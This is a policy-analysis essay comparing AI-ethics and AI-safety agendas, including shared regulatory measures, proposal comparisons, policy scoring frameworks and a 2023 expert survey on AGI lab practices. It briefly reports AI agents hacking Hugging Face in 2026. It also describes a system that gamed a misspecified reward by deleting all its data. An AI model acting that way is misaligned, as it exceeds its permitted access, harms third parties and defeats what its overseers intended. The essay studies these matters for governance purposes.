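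In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address the full spectrum of AI risk, including threats to individuals and vulnerable communities. Many people applauded her for mentioning current harms. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected that Harris had still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". Chen directs policy at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology.

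How much credibility people transfer in this way is hard to measure. The related claim that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms is easier to test, and researchers have since run survey experiments on it. The objection about credibility doesn't depend on their results, because a researcher can reasonably refuse to endorse a statement she believes is false even if it distracts no one.

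### A shared list doesn't say what comes first

In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the European non-profit, which investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously. They think work on accountability and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but not when one side treats the risk of extinction as categorically more important than everything else.

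Loi and colleagues criticize the use of expected value, in which a person multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. If a trillion people might live in the future, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. The tests of hiring software in the imaginary country prevent injury to 1,500 people a year. On these numbers the tests would never come first, even if they were somewhat better. This is why Loi and colleagues call the two perspectives "structurally at odds", even though the measures may be compatible.

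They also doubt the calculation's inputs. The probability that AI will wipe out humanity comes from asking experts to judge something that has never happened, whereas a coin's probability comes from repeated throws. Rights don't fit into the calculation at all, because on many moral views a large enough benefit to others does not excuse violating someone's basic rights. The calculation may also favour dangers that are easy to model. Loi and colleagues describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can respond to an existential threat. They consider it about as plausible as a misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it much less attention, but they admit that the point needs empirical research.

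The argument works against people who let the far future dominate their calculations. Many people who worry about catastrophe don't, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of those alive today would be reason enough to worry. If only people alive today count, the calculation can come out either way. The objection to shared lists still holds, however, because people who aren't longtermists can also disagree about what the first ten inspectors should do.

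Such disagreements are easier to see in budgets than in lists. In its April paper, the institute proposed that any national AI laboratories set up by governments should spend at least 25% of their resources on technical safety research, but it set no share for research on discrimination. Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has directed to alignment research. That figure doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

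### Companies may prefer distant risks

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it concentrates on dangers that don't threaten their current business. Their profits are safe as long as superintelligent AI stays under control, and would no longer matter if it escaped. A company can also present itself as responsible by funding safety research, without answering for emotional manipulation by its chatbots or for the conditions of the workers who train them.

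Critics have pressed this hardest on licensing. After the chief executive of OpenAI and others testified to the US Senate in 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* that a licence could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise". Companies would point to their licences and carry on as before, without real liability when their systems failed. She thought that industry figures who talk about future AI also postpone accountability.

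Long lists of proposals can cause delay in the same way. The Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI between September and December 2023. Kak and Myers West, who jointly run AI Now, responded to the outcome in a statement that called the forums a stalling tactic and said a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Several organizations also warned, in a joint statement published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, that treating a narrow part of the industry as the primary experts on AI would concentrate power further and produce unsuitable rules.

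The objection applies more to some of the measures in the institute's papers than to others. A large company can absorb the cost of a licence and may welcome the trouble it causes smaller rivals, but under strict liability the company pays each time its product hurts someone. The six-month pause would have bound only the few companies able to train such models. If a coalition negotiates a policy that keeps the licence but drops liability, that is evidence that the coalition serves the industry.

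The claim that loss of control is commercially harmless has also become weaker since 2025. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, recorded in September 2026, the commentators traced much of the recent public alarm to July, when OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians from both parties called for regulation in response. The risk was hypothetical in the 2023 argument, but now it had an identifiable victim, and a company had to explain itself.

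### What the replies answer

The institute replied to its critics on the day the Stochastic Parrots statement came out. Its FAQs named discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as serious harms and described these and the risks of advanced AI as "not mutually exclusive challenges". They listed the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act, for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and for arms control on autonomous weapons. This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that the institute was indifferent to present harms. But the FAQs don't rank the two problems, and an organization can care about both while putting one first. They also don't help a researcher who objects to what signing the letter would imply.

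Ordinary risk management offers a way to handle the ranking. A chemical company may face spills this year and, over a few decades, climate policies that end its business. A competent board plans for both. It places each risk in a matrix by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it (for example, through insurance), or terminate the activity that causes it. The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, adds that the effort should be proportionate to each risk and that the responses should fit together.

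In such a matrix, bias in public services might be rated nearly certain with moderate impact, and an AI escaping control might be rated unlikely with enormous impact. Governments could address the bias now and take proportionate steps against the loss of control. People could also discuss the size of a risk separately from the political effect of talking about it, two questions that people conflated in the 2023 quarrel.

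The matrix brings hidden priorities into the open, since everyone has to place each risk somewhere. It also helps a little with design, because a regulator who has written down which risk a rule treats can notice when an amendment removes that protection. But the matrix doesn't determine whether a likely moderate harm comes before an unlikely enormous one. Someone still has to choose, and the two communities have no board to do it. Loi and colleagues would add that a box marked "unlikely" makes a guess look like a measurement, although they are open to borrowing quantitative and forecasting methods that account for rights and affected people.

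Risk management doesn't address credibility. Critics who think talk of extinction is part of the problem won't want to put extinction in a matrix, because that treats it as an ordinary risk. Risk management doesn't remove commercial motives either, and one of its standard responses is to transfer the risk, which critics accuse companies of doing to the public. But the critics don't object to risk assessment itself. According to a summary in AI Now Institute's *Press*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told *WIRED* in November 2026 to look to the standards and methods of risk assessment, while separating real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She wants to use those methods to decide which claims deserve attention, whereas the matrix gives every risk a place from the start.

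Others reply that division between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophic risk helps those who oppose all regulation. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 want rules mainly because of present harms, 25 want them mainly because of catastrophic risk, and 45 want no rules. Neither of the first two groups can pass rules alone, but together they have 55 votes. Commercial motives don't change this count, and disagreement about which problem comes first is a poor reason to end up with no rules.

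The argument shows that the 30 and the 25 should vote for the same bill, but not that they should sign the same letter. They can testify on different days, give their own reasons and criticize each other's, as the Stochastic Parrots statement did when it praised the labelling proposal and attacked the letter's picture of AI. This meets the objection about credibility better than a joint statement could, but gets less publicity. Whether it also protects the design of the rule depends on bargaining, because the 30 can insist on a clause about workers only if the others believe that they would otherwise withdraw their support.

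Researchers have also looked for common ground by working on shared problems. In November 2023, Lazar helped organize a meeting at Stanford University between researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between such groups but finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes they want. Such research can narrow disagreements about evidence, but it also annoys some people who use "safety" to mean preventing extinction. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the mixing of existential risk with diversity in generated images a "purposeful confusion of terms".

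By September 2026, political cooperation had gone further than cooperation between the two research communities. On *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that people on the left who distrusted AI companies had long distrusted the safety community too, because they saw it as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. She had doubted that the two groups would ever join forces, but a coalition formed when popular anger about data centres combined with the alarm over Hugging Face. This is one observer's account of a few weeks, but it fits Stix and Maas's idea that people can support the same demand for different reasons.

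The critics of 2023 still object to the framing. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

### The complaint from the safety side

People who fear a catastrophe also object to shared lists, because the measures they value most disappear from them. A list that everyone can sign tends to exclude whatever someone opposes, and few proposals have more opponents than stopping the development of a technology. The pause was the main demand of the institute's letter, but the April paper treated it as background and left it out of the seven recommendations. The institute said that governments could act on those recommendations whether or not the laboratories paused.

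Proposals that ask for less than a pause attract more supporters. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for preparations that would let the world slow AI development if necessary, rather than for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supported the letter and thought its statement ought to be uncontroversial. He argued that without this groundwork, companies and governments would be unable to coordinate later or would have to use much worse methods.

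Transparency laws draw a stronger version of this complaint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay that governments should first require companies to disclose information about their models, and write stricter rules once they have evidence. He also estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compared the two statements. California passed its transparency law in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The article argued that if a fairly light law took that long, there was no reason to expect binding ones in less than a year.

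The disagreement is about whether a modest law leads to a stronger one or takes its place. Suppose that in the imaginary country a reporting law lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and a moratorium would lower it by 0.40. If the reporting law gives the government the staff and evidence it needs for a moratorium, the safety community should welcome it. If legislators pass it and then do nothing more, the country misses a further reduction of 0.35 points. Both communities can fear this outcome, since legislators who have passed a reporting law may also think they have done enough about discrimination.

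By December 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that safety experts objected that the legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both from the left of American politics, were promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards were in place.

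## Lists and tables of measures said to serve both sides

While people argued over the pause letter, others listed measures that they thought both communities could support. *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* is a one-page list from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It is undated, but it quotes a brief that the AI Now Institute published in April 2023 and describes the European Union's AI Act as a proposal, so it was written between then and the Act's adoption in 2024. The non-profit chose three proposals that others had designed to reduce present harms and argued that they would also make advanced AI safer.

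The website Lawfare published two longer lists in 2024. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published in April, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argued that regulators need to oversee every stage of an AI system's life, from design to changes after release, whichever harms they worry about. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, published in August, Arnold and Toner (2024) urged "doomers" and "ethicists" to stop feuding while technology companies lobbied against any practical controls. Arnold and Toner both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

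Together the lists contain eleven measures.

| Measure | Reason concerning present harms | Reason concerning catastrophic risk | Included by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability for harm | Redress for misinformation and algorithmic bias | Companies make safety a priority from the start | All three |
| Scrutiny of training data | Less bias; no profit from copyrighted work without payment | Fewer systems with the wrong goals; slower capabilities research | Center for AI Safety |
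| Human oversight of automated systems | Limits bias and false information | People can detect and disable hazardous systems | Center for AI Safety |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Checks for toxic output | Shows how easily people can manipulate a model and what dangerous information it contains | Tokson and colleagues |
| Government screening before release | Part of regulating present harms | Regulators can find dangerous systems in time | Tokson and colleagues |
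| Rules on ownership and corporate governance | Laboratories comply with domestic law | Less of a race to release unsafe models | Tokson and colleagues |
| Expertise and staff in government | Regulators can keep up with industry | Same reason | Arnold and Toner |
| Better measurement of AI risks | Officials can compare systems | Same reason | Arnold and Toner |
| Independent audits | Companies no longer mark their own work | Same reason | Arnold and Toner |
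| Public tracking of AI incidents | Shows where to act now | Shows how more powerful systems might fail | Arnold and Toner |
| Disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems | Governments learn what companies know | Governments get early warnings | Arnold and Toner |

Arnold and Toner often give one reason that applies to both camps. For example, regulators need staff who understand the technology whether they worry about surveillance or superweapons. Stix and Maas recommended agreement without shared reasons, but here the camps share the reason too. This kind of agreement will probably last longer because neither camp depends on a side effect that an amendment could remove. However, most of these measures increase regulators' capacity without settling what regulators will require. The most specific one is that federal agencies should require outside certification for at least some of the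 AI systems they buy. Agencies buy both general-purpose models and software that processes benefit claims, so this requirement could serve both aims if the certification covers both dangerous capabilities and discrimination.

The lists also differ on red teaming. Tokson and colleagues recommend it, while Arnold and Toner complain that red teamers improvise and produce no measurements that others can reproduce.

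Liability is the only measure on all three lists, but the proposed rules differ. The Center for AI Safety wants to stop companies that build general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to the businesses that build on their models. Tokson and colleagues mean tort liability, the ordinary right to sue for an injury, and give self-driving cars as an example. Arnold and Toner want the government to start working out who should pay, on the principle that developers are responsible for AI that is unreasonably risky or harmful. If a hospital's chatbot, built on another company's model, recommended a fatal dose, a ban on disclaimers would let the family sue the model's developer. If liability also depended on whether the developer took unreasonable risks, the family would have to prove that it did.

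Liability deters less as disasters get bigger, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most 5% of their losses. A liability law could therefore prevent many dosing errors but do little to prevent the worst catastrophes, unless lawmakers add other rules, such as checks before release.

### The missing column

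None of the lists has a column for conflicts between the two sides' aims. Tokson and colleagues see "little reason" to expect that work on one category of risk will impede work on another, and Arnold and Toner picked policies because each might appeal to both camps. The scoring of the UN goals suggested that people who look for mutual benefits mostly find them.

A column for conflicts would have had some entries. Tokson and colleagues write that laws against immediate harms might deter open-source AI, which they count as a gain because open-source development is hard to regulate. But deterring it, like a strict publication norm, would also reduce access for researchers who test for bias. The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), written with Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects to regimes that rely mainly on audits because in practice these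 strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones. Anyone who counts concentrated power as a harm would list this as a conflict for Arnold and Toner's audits.

*Mapping AI Policy* takes more account of such problems. It lists seven design factors, including how a measure affects the concentration of power, and warns that they often conflict. For example, a measure that spreads AI among more developers may make enforcement harder.

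### Would one rule on training data serve both reasons?

The Center for AI Safety says that scrutinizing training data could reduce algorithmic bias, stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it, slow research on AI capabilities, and help prevent goal misspecification, in which developers train a system to pursue something other than what they meant. It doesn't say who must do what, for which systems, or who would check.

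| Reason | Who | Duty | Systems covered | Reports go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Employers, lenders and their software suppliers | Record where data about people came from, test results by group and correct them | Software that decides about individuals | Anti-discrimination agencies |
| Copyright | Developers of generative models | List the works used and pay the owners | Models that produce text, images or music | The public and the owners |
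| Wrong goals | Developers of the most capable models | Record which behaviour the training rewarded and test for shortcuts | Frontier models | A technical regulator, in confidence |
| Slower progress | Developers of the most capable models | Wait for approval of the data before training | Large training runs | A regulator that can refuse |

Goal misspecification often has little to do with where data come from. Tokson and colleagues mention an AI system that developers trained to sort data quickly. It found that deleting all the data was quickest, because the developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Inspecting the system for stolen or unrepresentative data would not have caught this mistake.

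Existing proposals show the same gap. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2023 plan in which OpenAI undertook to filter unsafe material out of its training data. The AI Now Institute wants to ban companies from using personal data for most purposes other than the one they collected it for. A filter for dangerous biology would not remove biased hiring records, and the ban would not cover papers on pathogens. Strict limits on sensitive data might even make bias harder to find, the problem that US federal agencies reported.

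Supporters who want to slow research could also disagree with other supporters over how to run the scheme. If companies can complete the paperwork in a week, people worried about bias may be content, but the rule will hardly delay a large training run. If approval takes a year, the rule slows progress but may also delay a lender that wants to replace a biased program with a fairer one.

A single statute could still bundle two measures by requiring every developer to record both its data and its training rewards, and to open the records to whichever agency needs them. Suppose that in the imaginary country the checks on hiring data prevent 400 injuries a year and do nothing about catastrophe, while the records of rewards lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 points and prevent no injuries. Each part is independent, but the bill as a whole is synergistic because it reduces both kinds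 of harm. If the legislature deletes either part, the remaining bill is independent. The bill's supporters would be closer to striking a bargain than to agreeing on one measure.

### Would one rule on human oversight serve both reasons?

The Center for AI Safety borrowed wording on human oversight from the EU's proposal, under which a person could override a decision that might cause harm. It expects oversight to reduce bias and misinformation, and to help people detect and disable hazardous AI systems before they do damage.

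The duty that would reduce bias falls on whoever uses the system, such as a bank. The bank would have to give a trained employee the time and authority to reverse a refusal, tell applicants how to appeal, and report the number of reversals to a consumer agency. The AI Now Institute similarly proposed barring companies from fully automating hiring, firing or the management of workers, and requiring them to tell users about any human alternative.

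Lawmakers would have to regulate both developers and the companies that rent out computing power to ensure that hazardous systems can be disabled. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated both. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it would have required developers of the most capable models to be able to shut a model down fully and to report serious incidents to the state's Attorney General. Operators of computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off a customer's access.

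Reversing a loan refusal and switching off a model are separate duties that work at different scales. A bank that receives 2,000 applications a day needs 40 reviewers if each can check 50. At that rate, an AI agent that takes 2 million actions a day would need 40,000, so people who want to control such agents would have to rely on alarms and a way to stop them. The European wording concerns high-risk systems in use, so it would not cover a dangerous model still in the laboratory.

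The duties overlap in one respect. If a bank can suspend its scoring program as soon as someone discovers a bias, it can protect every later applicant. A rule requiring anyone who runs a high-stakes system to name a person with the power to stop it would help reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. The rule would not give people the bank has already refused a way to appeal, or require a technical test that the shutdown works.

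### How CSET compared five proposals

Narayanan and colleagues, writing for CSET in November 2025, started from five American proposals rather than from measures that both camps might like. They broke each proposal into four parts: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how.

- **OpenAI's approach to frontier risk** (October 2023) mainly covers the company's own internal practices.
- **Zero Trust AI Governance** (August 2023) is the proposal from AI Now and its partners.
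- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is a preprint by 24 scholars from think tanks, universities, companies and a law firm.
- **SB 1047** (2024) is the vetoed California bill.
- **The Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks** (April 2024) comes from Senator Mitt Romney and three other senators.

Narayanan and colleagues then identified each proposal's assumptions, the conditions that must be true for it to succeed. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the chosen people can do the job. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, so it would have worked only if enough competent auditors existed. Comparing "why" and "what" with "how" shows whether the tools would achieve the goal. Labels on synthetic media, for example, must survive a screenshot. They count an assumption as shared if at least two proposals depend on it.

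The comparison leaves out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely covered the order of steps. It therefore can't be used to answer critics who object that shared lists don't show which measures should come first.

| Proposals | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|
| All five | Safety and risk-management frameworks or standards are necessary; developers, users and government must share information; company disclosures about AI development are useful |
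| Four | Government has the technical talent; outside auditors exist and can do the work; developers can put general guidance into practice; people can identify frontier risks before they cause harm; rules need compliance mechanisms; someone must monitor the impact of AI |
| Three | Incident reporting is necessary; developers can prevent the theft or leak of a model |
| Two or three | Watermarks or records of origin work; people can trace harm back to an AI system; computing companies can tell who is training a frontier model |

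Agreement is stronger on institutions than on techniques. Most proposals depend on auditors, standards and capable officials, but Narayanan and colleagues found no consensus on which techniques reduce harm. Watermarking tools exist, but researchers dispute how robust they are. The other techniques in the last row need monitoring or investigative methods that are still immature. Identifying frontier risks early is the only technique that four proposals share. AI Now's proposal is the exception because it concentrates on harms such as violations of consumer and civil rights.

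All five proposals need information sharing, but they differ in what is shared and with whom. OpenAI planned to tell other laboratories about weaknesses in its models and to publish system cards, documents that explain how a system works. The senators wanted developers to notify a new oversight body before training begins. SB 1047 would have required developers to send safety protocols and audit reports to the Attorney General. The AI Now Institute wants companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to publish documentation in a federal database, the only measures of these that would be much use to a rejected job applicant.

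Narayanan and colleagues add that a blank cell in their comparison means only that the proposal doesn't address the assumption. The scholars and AI Now don't address theft prevention, for example, perhaps because they consider it unimportant or expect no solution soon. Two proposals are also a low threshold for "shared", and Narayanan and colleagues suggest a higher one for larger samples.

The choice of proposals matters more. CSET wanted proposals about frontier models but made an exception for AI Now's, the only one of the five that centres on present harms. The other four centre on catastrophic or extreme risks, so an assumption can appear in four of the five proposals without appearing in AI Now's.

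### A recount that starts from AI Now's proposal

Counting only the measures in the AI Now proposal removes this advantage. The right-hand column relies on the duties that Narayanan and colleagues list for the other four.

| Measure in the AI Now proposal | Other proposals with something similar |
|---|---|
| Standards that companies must meet | All four, though OpenAI's are its own |
| Disclosure about how companies build and test systems | All four |
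| Monitoring after release | Three |
| Checks by outsiders | Three: OpenAI's red teamers, the scholars' and SB 1047's auditors |
| Reports of serious risks or incidents | Two: the scholars, SB 1047 |
| Records of origin for synthetic media | One: OpenAI |
| Support for people who sue over harm | One, loosely: SB 1047's civil liability |
| Vigorous enforcement of existing discrimination and consumer law | None |
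| Bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition | None |
| Limits on secondary use of personal data | None |
| Separation of cloud computing from large-scale commercial AI | None |
| Notice to users, with any human alternative | None |

Seven of the twelve measures have a counterpart in the other proposals, but only four appear in most of them. Nearly all the overlap comes from AI Now's third principle, which makes companies prove that their systems are harmless, though the exact counts depend on how finely one divides the proposal. The other two principles call for immediate enforcement of existing law and for simple prohibitions, and only their support for plaintiffs has a counterpart elsewhere.

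The recount also removes measures that the other proposals share but AI Now's lacks: computing thresholds, screening of cloud customers, protection for whistleblowers and measures against model theft. Some of these could have an entry in a conflict column. Both SB 1047 and the senators' framework have computing companies check who their customers are. The bill calls for collecting customers' identity, payment method and internet address, and the framework calls for close attention to foreign persons. These checks may help catch someone training a dangerous model, but they also extend surveillance and could lead to discrimination by nationality.

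Even the measures with a counterpart in all four proposals may cover different systems. SB 1047 was about "critical harm", such as mass casualties from biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. A hiring program that unfairly cost 1,500 people $20,000 each would do only $30 million in damage, and discrimination wasn't on the bill's list of harms. Its developer could have complied fully with the duty to write a safety protocol without examining the program for bias. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, gives hiring software as an example of a product whose maker should have to account for its harms before release.

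Licensing is harder to count as a measure that serves both sides. The scholars and the senators propose licences for frontier models. AI Now points to the approval of new medicines, where about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, but says it isn't necessarily asking for a similar agency for AI. It could probably support approval before release if the requirement covered ordinary products. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West says OpenAI limits its calls for regulation, for example to models above a particular threshold, and that this excludes everything the company already sells.

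### Scoring policies risk by risk

The lists give each measure a tick for each side, but in 2026 several authors tried scores instead. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 texts, including laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations, against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means the text doesn't mention the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk without operative provisions, 2 means it contains specific provisions, and 3 means audits, penalties or other enforcement back those provisions. The 609 scores average 0.64.

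Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight risk areas, at 1.04. Human and societal risks averaged 0.35, and economic and systemic risks 0.30. Franklin thinks coverage follows what institutions already know how to do. For example, AI companies already run safety evaluations, but protecting workers from displacement would need labour ministries and education systems to act together.

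The unevenness is clearest in company policies. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on both alignment and security, while the EU's AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security. On economic risks, Anthropic scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind 0. Franklin argues that companies cover the risks they need to control to keep selling and neglect those they help cause, such as market concentration. No company policy scored 3 in any category, because none has outside enforcement.

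These are one person's judgements, although Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them. The scale also has no negative numbers. A law that makes companies keep every user's queries for five years, with fines for those that don't, could score 3 on security but would score 0 on privacy, the same as a law unrelated to privacy. On the seven-point scale for the UN goals, it would score below zero.

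*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) applies 25 criteria in five categories to a country's whole set of policies. Evaluators look for operative provisions, so a policy can earn credit on advanced AI without using the term "frontier AI". They also consider whether any institution is responsible for carrying out an objective and what burdens a policy places on those it regulates. Judging a measure this way is better than going by its name, although a high score isn't evidence that the policy reduced any harm.

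The choice of categories can exclude one agenda before anyone starts scoring. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, sorts cases by how governance failed. Only 7 of the 26 AI incidents its developers tested fitted the scheme. They set aside the other 19 as product harms, including cases of bias, a wrongful arrest and an error in a welfare algorithm. This was deliberate, because they wanted to study governance failures rather than every harm from AI. But a wrongful arrest can also be a governance failure, if it happens because no authority checks the software that police use.

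The largest of these comparisons, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), covers 684 US federal documents. An AI model scored each document from 1 (no mention) to 3 (detailed measures) on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. Hung and colleagues compared the scores with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk.

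If experts rate health care's vulnerability to a risk at 4 out of 5, Hung and colleagues convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1, which gives (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. If 40% of the documents that mention the risk also mention health care, the gap in attention is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. They then adjust for the share of those documents that describe measures in detail. If a quarter do, the adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. Coverage becomes √(0.40 × 0.325), or about 0.36, and the gap widens to 0.39.

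Robustness and system security received more attention than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. Experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable, but these sectors received less attention than public administration and national security. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it received the top score.

Hung and colleagues warn that the gaps rank sectors and do not measure how badly the government regulates them. The documents include bills that never passed and mostly exclude general laws that also apply to AI. AI Now's first demand is that agencies enforce the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes against companies that use AI. An agency could prevent a great deal of discrimination this way without adding any documents to the count.

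## Expert surveys that rate measures risk by risk

A survey collects the judgement of many people, whereas lists and scores of AI measures mostly record that of a few authors. If a survey covers each kind of harm separately, readers can use the answers to label measures as reducing present harms, catastrophic risk or both. An expert who thinks a measure would reduce both discrimination and the danger of biological weapons has in effect called it synergistic. In 2023 researchers asked experts which measures AI companies should adopt. A year later another team asked which risks each measure would reduce, which is much closer to a test of the labels.

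### Fifty statements about what AI companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The seven researchers all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. To decide whom to invite, they chose sectors, then organizations, then individuals, and added some experts from elsewhere. They invited 92 people, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about a month after the pause letter.

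Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AI laboratories. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind. The named respondents include Stuart Russell, as well as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, who had both written about the divide between near-term and long-term concerns. None of the Stochastic Parrots authors is named, though 18 respondents stayed anonymous.

The 50 statements describe practices that AGI laboratories should follow. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". They had to answer 30 and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, an average of at most 22 seconds for each required statement.

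On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. All but one of the 50 statements had majority support.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.88 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Restrict who can use a model and how | 98.0% | 1.80 |
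| Commission outside red teams | 98.0% | 1.76 |
| Notify a state body before release | 72.5% | 0.90 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 55.6% | 0.89 |
| Let other laboratories examine a model | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than any other | 56.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other laboratories before release | 42.1% | 0.44 |

The statement about notifying people whom a model will harm is one of the few that plainly concern present harms. Its score is low partly because 8 of the 36 people who rated it chose "I don't know". Of the other 28, 20 (71%) agreed.

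Laboratory staff were more enthusiastic than the rest, with ratings averaging 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues report both gaps as statistically significant, but they probably overstate the significance. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, whose statistic can't exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 25 laboratory staff and at most 13 academics, the maximum would be 325. The published figure is 325,295, which is possible only if the researchers entered every rating as a separate observation. One person's 50 ratings aren't independent, so the data contained much less information than the number of observations suggests.

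Laboratory staff's support varied from statement to statement. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while everyone else gave 1.9. They gave 0.5 to notifying a state body before release, while academics gave 1.5. Both measures would constrain their employers. But they were more willing than academics or civil society to let rival laboratories and independent researchers examine their models. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with groups of a dozen people even large differences can fail to reach significance.

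### Conflicts that the ratings did not show

None of the 50 statements mentions discrimination, copyright, privacy or working conditions. Schuett and colleagues took the statements from the laboratories' own practices and plans, published proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Every statement is also about what a laboratory should do, so the list could not include rules about employers, lenders or the police.

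Some respondents filled this gap with suggestions for further practices. They wanted laboratories to reveal where training data come from, disclose their data and labour practices, and set up ways to hear from the communities their models affect. These resemble the demands in the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the pause letter. Each suggestion came from a single respondent, so the survey doesn't show how many others would have agreed.

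The statements were also too short to show conflicts. Nobody disagreed that laboratories should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models, and 98% agreed that laboratories should closely monitor how people use their systems. Together these practices resemble the imaginary country's conflicting rule on recording every user's identity and queries. The statements don't cover how long a company may keep its records or who may see them.

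The privacy problem came up instead at an online workshop that Schuett and colleagues held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. Participants raised the open question of how to monitor the use of AI systems while respecting users' privacy. They also mentioned that a laboratory's opponents could use its risk disclosures as evidence in a lawsuit. Disclosure and liability are two of the measures that people most often propose as common ground, and each could weaken the other. A company that fears lawsuits will report less, unless the law requires the report or limits its use in court.

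Laboratories could combine two of the measures rated as a compromise. Earlier proposals to keep powerful models secret threatened the work of people who test models for bias. In the survey, 84% agreed that laboratories should not open-source a powerful model unless they can show that it is sufficiently safe, and 84% agreed that laboratories should give independent researchers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user query a model without receiving a copy. API access is enough to find out whether a model gives worse answers about some groups of people, but usually not to find out which training data caused the problem.

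Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and called this "a feature, not a bug" because others could fill in the details later. Stix and Maas had warned against such vagueness. The survey also didn't specify when laboratories should adopt each practice, and Schuett and colleagues admitted that some respondents may have had the present in mind and others a time when AGI is near.

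### Rating each measure against four risks

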